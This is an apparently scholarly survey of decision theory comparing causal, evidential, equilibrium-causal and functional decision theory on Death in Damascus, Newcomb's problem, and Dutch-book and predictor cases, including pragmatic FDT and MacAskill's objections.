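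A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Any box he buys therefore has a 0.25 chance of containing the $3, so he expects to get back 75 cents and lose 25 cents, and EDT recommends buying neither.

CDT recommends buying a box. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains $3. The probabilities that each box contains $3 therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least ½. Buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

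Updating to equilibrium doesn't help. Suppose that when the seller wrongly predicts what a buyer will do, she always expects him to take the other box. The scores then depend on the buyer's expectations as follows:

| What the buyer expects to do | Score for the first box | Score for the second box | Score for buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$0.25 | $1.25 | 0 |
| Buy either, with even odds | $0.50 | $0.50 | 0 |
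| Buy the second box | $1.25 | −$0.25 | 0 |

If he becomes sure that he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and each scores at least $1.25. The buyer therefore settles at even odds between the boxes. He would pay up to $1.50 for either, although he expects the one he buys to contain 75 cents on average. Deliberation lowers the better score as far as possible, but the score stays positive.

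The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer's choice correctly only 51% of the time, by putting $2.02 instead of $3 in the box she expects the buyer not to take. A CDT buyer still values at least one box at slightly more than a dollar, and she makes about a cent per sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are predictable even in games where being predictable hurts them. One program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

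A buyer with a coin the seller can't predict would make an average profit of 50 cents by letting it choose his box. But a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin. The seller can also discourage him by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss it. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so according to CDT he shouldn't do it.

One might also object that the seller profits only because she knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed. The seller would then know no more about their contents than the buyer, and would still profit.

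### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents.

On Monday, a CDT buyer can't control what he will do on Tuesday, so he forecasts it. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He pays 20 cents to avoid this, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of bets a *Dutch book* if an agent accepts them one by one and together they guarantee a loss.

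This challenges the distinction between ratings and forecasts. The buyer uses his forecast on Monday, when he is predicting, and would use his causal rating on Tuesday, when he is choosing. Although he never confuses the two, he values the same purchase at −25 cents on Monday and +50 cents on Tuesday, and holding both valuations costs him 20 cents.

Schwarz defends this kind of inconsistency in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. His example also comes from Ahmed. A transparent box is empty, and an opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

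| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the predictor was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that the predictor was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that the predictor was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that the predictor was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the bet comes second, an agent that trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was right. Yet the first row is always worse than the fourth, and the third always worse than the second. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like another person's. Two prisoners who both defect could have done better by both cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone.

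Oesterheld and Conitzer object that nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, whereas in Newcomb's problem a CDT agent changes its mind about committing to one box only after the predictor has examined the agent. Schwarz can answer this well by saying that the agent controls a different choice on each day. But that explains only why the buyer pays 20 cents to avoid Tuesday's sale, not why he should buy a box on Tuesday, when he has only one choice to make and can simply keep his dollar.

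Schwarz also considers a version of his example in which the agent makes both choices at once. Suppose the predictor foresees even how the agent breaks ties. If the agent simply compares the four rows at even odds, betting that the predictor was wrong scores $75 and betting that it was right scores $25. The agent therefore bets against a predictor it believes to be infallible. On Schwarz's measure, being undecided between the first and third rows is worth $75, because the agent expects to win the bet whichever it picks. No single row scores higher, so the agent can remain undecided between those two rows and bet on the predictor. But this depends on an exact tie, since betting against the predictor also scores $75. If a correct bet against the predictor won $76 instead of $75, the second and fourth rows would each score $75.50, and the agent would again have no equilibrium.

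In a follow-up, Schwarz proves a limited guarantee of consistency. If a plan has the highest causal expected utility for someone who is sure she will follow it, then the rest of the plan still has the highest causal expected utility after she has carried out the first part. Refusing both of the seller's offers isn't such a plan, because a buyer who was sure he would refuse them would think both boxes were probably full, and would want to buy one.

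Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two ways of changing CDT. One is for the agent to follow the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. It would then refuse the Monday offer but would still buy a box if Tuesday's sale were its only decision. This rule can also make irrelevant choices matter. If someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday, she should take one box under this rule. Without the peppermint decision, she should take both.

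Their other proposal works better. The buyer could have a range of probabilities that each box is full, rather than a single one, and judge each purchase by the worst of them. Each box might well be empty, so he buys neither, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent following the same rule would turn down the survival ticket and pay for Ahmed's coin, which has a ½ chance of saving him wherever Death is. But these answers come from pessimism, not from what the agent knows about the predictor. With an equally wide range of probabilities, he would also refuse the ticket against Average Death, even though it is worth $4.50 there.

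### Beliefs that change with the choice

Another causalist reply relies on the fact that deliberating about different prizes can lead an agent to different beliefs. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses this fact to answer an argument by Adam Elga. Elga describes someone who is almost certain that a particular deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature. In one problem, she can bet on the theory by raising her hand. In the other, a version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize depends on whether the distant past was such that, under those laws, she would raise her hand. Causalists want her to raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second. Elga proves that no single set of probabilities can support both choices.

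Fusco replies that an agent who starts both problems with the same beliefs may finish them with different ones. In her illustration, you live in Hoboken and think it 75% likely that you will stay there tonight instead of taking a free bus to Secaucus. In the first problem, a reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Staying has an expected payoff of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75, so you lean further towards staying and become more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In the second, another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and there is $5 for you in Secaucus either way. Going is $5 better whatever she predicted, and as you lean towards it you become less confident that she expected you to stay.

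This seems a good answer to Elga if the agent faces the problems separately. Fusco concedes that it doesn't work if the agent faces them together, because she can't end up with two different sets of beliefs. Fusco then adds up the payoffs and treats the result as a new problem. Staying in Hoboken now pays $30 or nothing, and going to Secaucus pays $25 or $20. Neither option dominates, so CDT's recommendation depends on the agent's beliefs, and with her initial beliefs it recommends going.

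Adding up the payoffs doesn't stop CDT from buying the survival ticket, since the four buttons already combine the city and the bet into a single problem. Fusco's case differs because her bus journey looks better as you become more likely to take it, while each city in Death in Damascus looks worse as the man becomes more likely to choose it. When he chooses, his beliefs change and he realizes that the ticket is worthless, but he has already paid for it. Likewise, the buyer agrees with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents once he has handed over his dollar.

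### Demski's argument

Demski asked whether losses of this kind are limited to a few strange cases. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he argued that a bookmaker may be able to exploit a CDT agent whenever the causal expectation of an act differs from its conditional expectation, which is the payoff the agent expects given that it performs the act. He didn't try to say exactly which problems this covers, and he later replaced the post with a revised version.

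An example with invented figures shows how such an argument can work. Suppose Death is right 90% of the time, and consider a promise to pay $10 if the man stays in Damascus and survives. Given that he stays, he has a 10% chance of surviving. The promise's conditional expectation is therefore $1, but its causal expectation at equilibrium is about $5.

1. In the afternoon, the bookmaker offers the man $1.10 for making the promise. The deal is off if he goes to Aleppo. He is still forecasting his choice, so he values the promise at $1 and accepts.
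2. When he chooses a city, the bookmaker lets him combine staying with buying an identical promise for $4. He now values it at about $5, so if he stays, he buys it.

If he stays, the promises cancel and he loses $2.90 whether or not he survives. If he flees, he loses nothing. The bookmaker can spread the loss by adding a bet, fair at even odds, that pays the man $1.45 if he stays and costs him $1.45 if he flees. He then loses $1.45 whatever he does. If the causal expectation were lower than the conditional one, the bookmaker would reverse the trades.

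The argument needs several assumptions. The act must have a positive probability, and the guaranteed loss shrinks as that probability does. That probability must also come from the possibility that the man chooses the act. If he might end up in Aleppo only by boarding the wrong caravan, his expectations given that he goes there would reflect accidents rather than decisions. The first bet must have little effect on his later choice, so the sums must be small compared with what else is at stake. The bookmaker must also be able to attach the second bet to the act itself. If the man could settle on a city before considering the purchase, he would value the promise at $1 and refuse.

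A causalist can apply Schwarz's reply to the two trades, since the man makes them at different times and each is right by CDT's standard when he makes it. But the second trade is already bad by his own forecast, because in a single act he stays and pays $4 for something worth $1 to people who stay.

The argument doesn't show that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is a mistake. An equilibrium CDT agent is certain that it will take both, and when an act is certain, P(s | a) equals P(s), so its causal and conditional expectations are the same. Taking one box has zero probability, so the bookmaker has no difference between the expectations to exploit. He also can't exploit an undecided agent that faces Average Death, because its act is no further evidence about where Average Death is. The two expectations differ only when the agent is undecided and the predictor's guess still matches the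 agent's final act.

An agent in that position can close the gap by choosing by conditional expectations, as EDT does, or it can keep evaluating acts by what would happen if it performed them and change its view of what would happen. Levinstein and Soares take the second approach in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they argue from Ahmed's coin that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave out some of the ways the world depends on a choice.

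## Choosing the output of a decision procedure

An equilibrium CDT agent learns about the predictor's guess by updating on its own inclinations, but it holds its beliefs about that guess fixed when it compares its options. Functional decision theory (FDT) instead builds the connection between choice and guess into the agent's model of the problem, so that the guess changes with each option the agent considers.

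### What an FDT agent supposes

A causal model contains an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To find out what an act would bring about, one deletes the equation for the act, sets the act to a fixed value and recalculates the other variables. Statisticians call this an *intervention* and write it do(act = *a*). *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) applies it to the smoking lesion: if we set the agent's smoking by hand, the lesion stays as it was, because smoking doesn't cause it. In this notation, the CDT formula is

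CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(act = a)) · u(a, s)

If the act has no effect on the state, P(s | do(act = a)) is just P(s), as in the earlier formula.

An FDT agent intervenes further back. It regards its act as the output of a decision function, which takes the agent's beliefs, preferences and observations as inputs and returns an option. Let F be the function's output for the agent's current inputs. The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* then amounts to

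FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(F = a)) · u(a, s)

A function can't return two different outputs for the same input. So when the agent supposes that F is *a*, it also supposes that every copy of the function returns *a* and that every reliable prediction of the function changes to match, while holding everything else fixed. The agent is still choosing an act and doesn't have to pick a new function to run.

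*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that choosing an act is equivalent to choosing a function's output when the function has only one relevant instance. Other people may use the same function as the smoker, but their choices don't affect her health, so FDT and CDT both recommend smoking.

### Why the agent stays in Damascus

The man in Damascus compares two suppositions. If his function returned "flee", he would go to Aleppo, and Death, having foreseen this, would be there too. He would die and pay the fare, for a payoff of −1. If it returned "stay", he and Death would both be in Damascus, for a payoff of 0. The second payoff is higher, so he stays.

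EDT gives the same two scores, but an evidentialist treats the act as evidence about where Death is, whereas the FDT agent treats Death's location as depending on what its function returns.

FDT also needs no loop of revisions. Once the man is sure that he will stay, he is sure that Death is in Damascus, and a CDT agent with those beliefs would want to flee. An FDT agent with the same beliefs still gives fleeing a score of −1, because when it supposes that it flees, it also supposes that Death predicted this.

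The connection is easiest to see if Death mentally runs a copy of the man's decision function, but Levinstein and Soares don't require this. Even if Death knows nothing about how the man thinks and simply looks him up in a reliable appointment book, they hold that the entry depends on the man's function, and that it lists Damascus *because* the function returns "stay". A causalist will reject this step, since the entry existed before the man chose.

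FDT also recommends buying Ahmed's coin. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the coin costs $1 and the journey to Aleppo is free. The coin is worth 499 under both FDT and CDT. But CDT always rates at least one of the cities above the coin, whereas FDT scores both cities at 0, because Death would be in whichever city the man's function returned. If the function returned "buy the coin", Death would foresee the purchase but not how the coin would land.

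Levinstein and Soares think another of their cases is a more general counterexample to CDT. The journey to Aleppo is again free, and the man can also pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501 to him.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
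| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities have a higher payoff than the mountain wherever Death is, so CDT never recommends climbing, however the agent revises its beliefs. A CDT agent dies in one of the cities and gets 0. An FDT agent assigns 0 to the cities and 500 to the mountain, so it climbs, meets Death there and gets 500.

Levinstein and Soares think the right answer here is fairly clear, but accept that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided. Yet the two cases have the same structure, since each includes an option that is worse in every state but leads to a better outcome when the predictor is accurate. Someone who takes both boxes can say that Death, like Newcomb's predictor, happens to reward irrationality.

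### When the output has to be a probability

Levinstein and Soares assume for simplicity that the decision procedure is deterministic, and don't work through a case with a distribution predictor. An FDT agent that could return only "stay" or "flee" would do badly against Average Death, who knows the agent's probabilities but draws his own city. If the function returned "stay", Average Death would be certain to go to Damascus. The options would again score 0 and −1, so the agent would stay and die, although it could have survived half the time by tossing a coin.

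The function must therefore be able to return a probability. Suppose it returns *p*, and the agent then flees with probability *p*. Average Death's probability of going to Aleppo depends on the same output, so it is also *p*. But the function doesn't determine how either random draw comes out. The agent has to suppose that the two probabilities change together while the draws remain independent, which means that

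P(agent flees and Average Death is in Aleppo | do(F = *p*)) = *p*²

Against Death, this probability is *p*, because he foresees the agent's draw. The scores are

Death: U(*p*) = −*p*

Average Death: U(*p*) = 2,000*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*

The best output against Death is 0, which means staying for certain. Against Average Death it is 1999/4000, which equilibrium CDT narrowly misses.

One can also treat the random draw as an input. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before it decides, and its function assigns a city to each result. Death sees the agent's coin, while Average Death tosses his own coin and applies the same function to the result of his own toss.

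| What the function returns | Payoff against Death | Payoff against Average Death |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on heads and on tails | 0 | 0 |
| Flee on heads and on tails | −1 | −1 |
| Flee on heads, stay on tails | −0.5 | 499.5 |
| Stay on heads, flee on tails | −0.5 | 499.5 |

With a finer random device, such as a wheel with 4,000 equal sectors, the agent can reach 1999/4000 exactly.

An agent can therefore overestimate dependence as well as underestimate it. If it assumed that Average Death's coin always matched its own, it would expect to die whatever it did, and would needlessly stay in Damascus. FDT avoids this mistake only if the agent's model specifies what the predictor can access, because the formula doesn't supply that information.

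### Separating an act from its rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, offer a way to draw these differences. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In a *mechanised* graph, each ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, which sets the variable's probabilities given its other causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's *decision rule*. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows form two paths from the rule to the payoff:

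decision rule → act → payoff

decision rule → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

The predictor's method depends on the agent's rule because the predictor has tailored it to this agent. The theories differ in what they do to the graph:

- **EDT** conditions on the act. Learning the act is evidence about the rule, and so about the predictor's method and the prediction. Taking one box makes it likely that the million is there, so the agent takes one box.
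- **CDT** intervenes on the act. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the rule or anything that depends on it. The prediction has the same probability for both options, and the agent takes both boxes.
- **FDT** intervenes on the rule. The act and the prediction both lie downstream, so both change, and the agent takes one box.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would, in principle, reveal the probabilities CDT uses. An experimenter would find similar agents facing the same problem and assign each an act at random, intervening from outside so that the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. The man in Damascus isn't like these agents, because Death has foreseen whatever he does. A causalist can reply that the man needn't believe he is like them, and that he imagines the intervention only to separate what his act causes from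 what it merely indicates.

FDT, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, has two further features. One is *updatelessness*, which means that the agent doesn't condition on its observations when it evaluates a rule. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million takes both boxes under EDT and CDT, since its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Under FDT it takes only the larger box, because it evaluates the rule as though it hadn't yet looked. Updatelessness makes no difference in the Damascus case, because the man hasn't seen Death's book.

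The other feature is a *logical* notion of causation. For example, two prisoners might run identical source code on separate machines. Under the ordinary physical notion, changing the rule that one machine produces from the code does not affect the other machine, so a prisoner who intervenes on her own rule should defect. Under the logical notion, she supposes that the code produces a different rule wherever it runs. This also changes the other prisoner's rule, so the prisoner who intervenes should cooperate.

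In Newcomb's problem, the physical notion is enough. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of CDT that intervenes on the rule in an ordinary causal graph. It also takes one box, because the predictor's method is a physical effect of the agent's rule. The physical notion would also be enough in Death in Damascus if Death compiled his book by studying the man.

### Where equilibrium CDT fits

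Equilibrium CDT isn't among the theories that MacDermott and colleagues classify, but their graph has an obvious place for it. Let *r* be the rule that the agent finds itself inclined to follow. The agent scores each act by

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | rule = *r*) · u(a, s)

If *r* is "flee with probability *x*", the probability that Death is in Aleppo is also *x*, and the scores are the familiar 1,000*x* for staying and 999 − 1,000*x* for fleeing. The agent conditions on its new rule each time its inclination shifts.

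The agent therefore conditions on the rule but intervenes only on the act. When it considers what would happen if it fled, the intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the rule stays at *r* and the probabilities for Death's location don't change. In *Statistical Death in Damascus*, Armstrong described equilibrium CDT as in a certain sense intermediate between CDT and FDT. That sense can be made precise, since the agent intervenes on the act, as CDT does, but also conditions on the rule, which is where FDT intervenes.

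Joyce treats *x* as a belief rather than a setting, but this changes little. An agent that follows a deterministic rule but doesn't know which one can average over the possible rules, weighting them by its choice probabilities, and get the same scores.

When the rule is random, MacDermott and colleagues' graph represents a distribution predictor. The rule sets the probabilities of both the act and the guess, but the act gives no further evidence about the guess once one knows the rule. To represent Death, one must add a separate node for the random draw, with arrows to both the act and the guess. The table shows what probability an agent that flees with probability *x* gives to Death being in Aleppo when it evaluates fleeing. The table assumes that the evidentialist knows its own rule.

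| Theory | What the agent does | Death | Average Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CDT | Intervenes on the act | Its current belief | Its current belief |
| Equilibrium CDT | Conditions on the rule, intervenes on the act | *x* | *x* |
| EDT | Conditions on the act | 1 | *x* |
| FDT | Intervenes on the rule | 1, for the rule "always flee" | *p*, for the rule "flee with probability *p*" |

Each version of CDT gives the same figure for both predictors. Intervening on the act cuts the arrows from both the random draw and the rule, so the comparison between cities is the same whether or not Death can see the draw.

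MacDermott and colleagues also describe an updateless version of EDT, which evaluates a rule by the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it follows that rule. Like FDT, it recommends staying against Death and a probability of 1999/4000 against Average Death. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers doubt are well defined. It requires the agent to be unsure which rule it follows, because one can't condition on an event with zero probability.

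### Supposing something mathematically false

An FDT agent that stays in Damascus has to work out what would have happened if its function had returned "flee". But a function's inputs fix its output, so if the function returns "stay" for these inputs, the statement that it returns "flee" for them is false in the same way as 7 + 5 = 13. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. One can evaluate an ordinary conditional as David Lewis does, by considering the closest possible world in which the supposition holds, but there is no such world for a counterpossible.

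A CDT agent doesn't face this difficulty when it imagines a different act. The man could have walked to Aleppo, even if he was never going to.

FDT has a problem only with the options the agent rejects. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* explains that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else, so supposing the function's actual output raises no problem. But every choice involves at least one rejected option, which the agent must evaluate in order to reject.

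Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend FDT, call this gap the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. Ideally, they would like an operation that revises the agent's probabilities to represent any given mathematical statement being true, but they don't know how to define one. Their formula instead takes as given a graph that shows what else would change if the function's output changed. Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer graphs that include logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues agree that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know.

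Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison applies well to an agent that is still unsure what its function will return, but less well to one that is almost certain it will stay and must still say where Death would be if it fled, because its choice is no longer an open question.

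Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises three more specific worries. One is that FDT agents could derive anything from a false output if they reasoned as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction. Mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. The man in Death in Damascus would then have to accept that if his function returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and also in Damascus.

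The agent's probabilities may also become incoherent. It presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while it supposes the false output, since otherwise it couldn't calculate anything. But basic arithmetic entails that the function returns its actual output. The agent would then be certain of basic arithmetic and certain that one of its consequences is false, which the probability axioms forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief, applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

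His remaining worry is that a claim about a function is completely general, whereas suppositions usually concern a particular event. Suppose a function returns one act for one problem and a different act for another. If we imagine it returning something else for the first problem, it is unclear whether we may hold its output for the second fixed. If we may not, FDT could recommend an act in the first problem because a different act would be useful in the second.

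In the coin example, say the function currently returns "stay" on both heads and tails, and the agent, facing Average Death, has seen heads. If the agent supposes that the function returns "flee" on heads and still returns "stay" on tails, its expected payoff over both results rises from 0 to 499.5. If it supposes that the output on tails also changes, its expected payoff falls from 0 to −1. The FDT formula doesn't determine which of these the agent should suppose. Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT avoids the question in this case, because the agent chooses the whole assignment of acts to observations at once. The question arises again whenever the function also handles a problem that the assignment doesn't cover.

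### Replacing the impossible supposition

Schwarz asks why an FDT agent should suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who would flee in this situation. Such an agent could certainly exist, even if it wouldn't be following FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They rejected it because the predictor has predicted the output of the agent's *actual* function. To make the prediction change, they argued, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its function does so as if that function behaved differently, which is again impossible.

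Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems too quick when the predictor has studied the agent. If the man had been the kind of person who flees, Death would have studied someone who flees, and the book would have said Aleppo. This supposition is possible, and it gives FDT's answer. The argument is better suited to a twin whose function matches the agent's by coincidence. If the agent had used a different function, its twin would still have used the old one, so both change only under the impossible supposition.

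Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops the same alternative more precisely. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer rigidly to the function the agent actually uses, or it can describe whichever function the agent uses in the situation under consideration. On the descriptive reading, "my decision algorithm returns *flee*" is false but not impossible, because the agent could have used another algorithm. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, argues that this reading still gives FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It also suits people, who rarely know which function describes their decisions.

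It doesn't help an agent that is certain which function it uses and holds this fixed whatever it supposes the function to return. Kocurek notes that such certainty may be reasonable for an artificial agent with access to its own source code, the kind of agent FDT's developers had in mind. For these agents, he answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence by distinguishing the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. An agent may give "not" an unusual meaning while it supposes a contradiction, but the theorist keeps the ordinary meaning, and in the theorist's terms the agent's probabilities can still obey the axioms.

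On this approach, we suppose that a function returns "flee" by reinterpreting some of the terms that describe it so that the statement is true, then checking what else is true under the new interpretation. Kocurek concedes that the problem "lingers", because there are far too many possible interpretations, and which are reasonable depends on the context.

His answer deals with the charge of incoherence but leaves open the question about the coin. "The function returns *flee* on heads" is true both under an interpretation that leaves the output on tails unchanged and under one that changes it. Someone still has to say which interpretation the agent should use.

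In the Damascus case, Death's guess is assumed to change with the man's output, and the graph includes that dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* relies on the same kind of assumption in each of its cases. This assumption is harder to justify when the predictor runs only a rough approximation of the man's function. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to change together.

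## Telling which correlations follow the choice

An FDT agent supposes that a prediction would change with its choice, but many accurate predictions wouldn't. Suppose one predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a faithful simulation of the agent, while another checks for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with taking both boxes. Their track records could be identical. But someone with the gene who takes only the opaque box will find it empty, because the choice doesn't change the gene.

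### Two experiments on a predictor

These predictors' guesses differ when somebody changes how people choose. Suppose half of a large group of subjects have the gene. Before the predictor examines them, an experimenter divides them at random and persuades one half to take one box and the other half to take both. The simulator's guesses change with the subjects' choices, but the gene reader still guesses from the gene, so it is right about only half the subjects.

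In the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues described, the experimenter imposes acts that neither predictor can foresee, so both would do no better than chance. To find out whether a prediction depends on how the subjects decide, the experimenter has to change their decision process before the predictor guesses.

Another experiment distinguishes outcome predictors from distribution predictors. The subjects agree in advance to let a fair coin decide their choice, and the experimenter tosses it only after the predictor has guessed.

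| Predictor | Do its guesses follow the persuasion? | How often do its guesses match the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictor | Yes | Always |
| Distribution predictor | Yes | Half the time |
| Gene reader | No | Half the time |

A causalist can accept all of these results. They show what an agent could gain by changing its decision procedure before the prediction is made, a gain that CDT already allows for. But anyone who wants to count some non-causal correlations and ignore others needs to know which row of the table applies, usually without being able to run the experiments.

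### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026, Armstrong proposed a version of FDT that he calls *pragmatic FDT*. It avoids both impossible suppositions and any general definition of when two algorithms are the same. The agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and the expected utility of that act. This is the baseline.
2. It searches for mappings that probably hold between its own decision process and some other process in the world.
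3. For each mapping, it finds the best rule for turning inputs into acts, on the assumption that the other process changes to match. It weights the result by the probability that the mapping holds, and assumes that the world otherwise behaves as the baseline says.
4. It adopts the mapping with the highest expected utility if this beats the baseline. If no mapping does, it performs the CDT act.

A mapping is a way of relabelling. Let *f* be the agent's decision function and *g* the other process, and let φ translate the agent's inputs and outputs into those of *g*. The mapping holds if

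*g*(φ(*i*)) = φ(*f*(*i*)) for every relevant input *i*

A mapping between two processes needn't cover everything that either one does. Two thermostats from rival firms can share the rule "switch the heating on below the set temperature" without sharing any circuitry. Armstrong wants agents to look for mappings with ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs to try to make them disagree, and running randomised trials on anyone who claims to be a predictor.

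With a simulator, the mapping takes the agent's decision to the simulated one. Let *p* be the probability that the mapping holds and *q* the baseline probability that the million is there. Then

One box, with the mapping: 1,000,000 · (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Both boxes, baseline: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

If the baseline comes from equilibrium CDT, the agent is sure that it would take both boxes, so *q* is close to 0 when the predictor is good. Taking one box is then better if *p* is above about 0.001.

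In the gene case, the agent finds no mapping because it has no reason to think the gene changes with its decision. It therefore takes both boxes and hopes it has the right gene.

Armstrong also considers a perceptive human judge who predicts by gut feeling. He thinks the connection here is real, but that the agent should usually take both boxes and be predicted correctly. This fits badly with his third step. If there is even a 10% chance that the judge's impression follows the agent's decision, taking one box gains 100,000 on average and gives up only 1,000. The advice is right only if the judge reacts almost entirely to things the decision doesn't alter, such as an honest face.

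The fourth step can make the agent reject a mapping it knows to be correct, a flaw that is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem. In Damascus, the baseline is 499.5. If the agent is certain that Death's prediction mirrors its decision, its best option is to stay, which is worth 0. Since 0 doesn't beat 499.5, the agent rejects the mapping and returns to CDT. For the same reason, it would buy one of the boxes in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale. CDT values the purchase at 50 cents or more, while under the mapping refusing is worth 0 and buying is worth less. Armstrong cites that sale as evidence against CDT, so he presumably doesn't want this result.

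The natural repair is to evaluate the CDT act under the mapping too, with the same weights, before comparing the acts. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is then better whenever *p* is above 0.001, whatever *q* is. In Damascus, the two cities still tie if the mapping fails, but if it holds, staying is better by the amount of the fare, so the agent stays.

### MacAskill's objections

Pragmatic FDT is partly a reply to *A critique of functional decision theory* (MacAskill, 2019), which argues that FDT's advice depends on distinctions that are arbitrary or don't exist.

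MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. It might go by nationality, for example, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would seem to treat this as a mere statistical correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, since the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor works.

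Armstrong accepts the verdict and thinks it is correct. Some invented figures support him. Suppose there are equally many Scots and English people, 90% of Scots take one box, and 90% of the English take both. A predictor that fills the opaque box for every Scot and for nobody else is right 90% of the time. The average winnings are:

| | Scots | English | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
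| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

People who take one box do far better overall, but only because most of them are Scots. Within each nation, people who take both boxes are $1,000 ahead. An evidentialist who knows her own nationality also takes both boxes, because she learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice. So if the intuition for taking one box rests on one-boxers getting rich, it shouldn't extend to this predictor.

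MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking case, that both inclines people towards taking only one box and puts money in the opaque box. FDT says to take both boxes. If another agent instead inspects the process and fills the box accordingly, MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend taking only one. He finds it arbitrary that adding an intermediary should change the advice.

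Pragmatic FDT can treat these cases the same way. The process stays the same whatever the agent decides, so an intermediary who only inspects the process is like one who reads the agent's genes, and the agent should take both boxes in both cases.

MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. He makes the process gradually more like a predictor, so at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Armstrong replies that the advice switches where a useful mapping appears. He adds that it may switch back at the far end of this progression, because an agent clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality.

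A sudden change of advice isn't necessarily a fault. With the repaired comparison, the advantage of one box is 1,000,000*p* − 1,000. This grows smoothly with *p* and passes zero at 0.001, so the agent loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly near that point. EDT also switches abruptly, at an accuracy of 0.5005. But this reply works only if the connection itself comes in degrees. An agent that knew everything about a half-formed predictor would be certain whether an exact mapping held, so *p* would be 0 or 1. It would need to ask how much the guess responds to its choice, which the slope of the dependence function measures.

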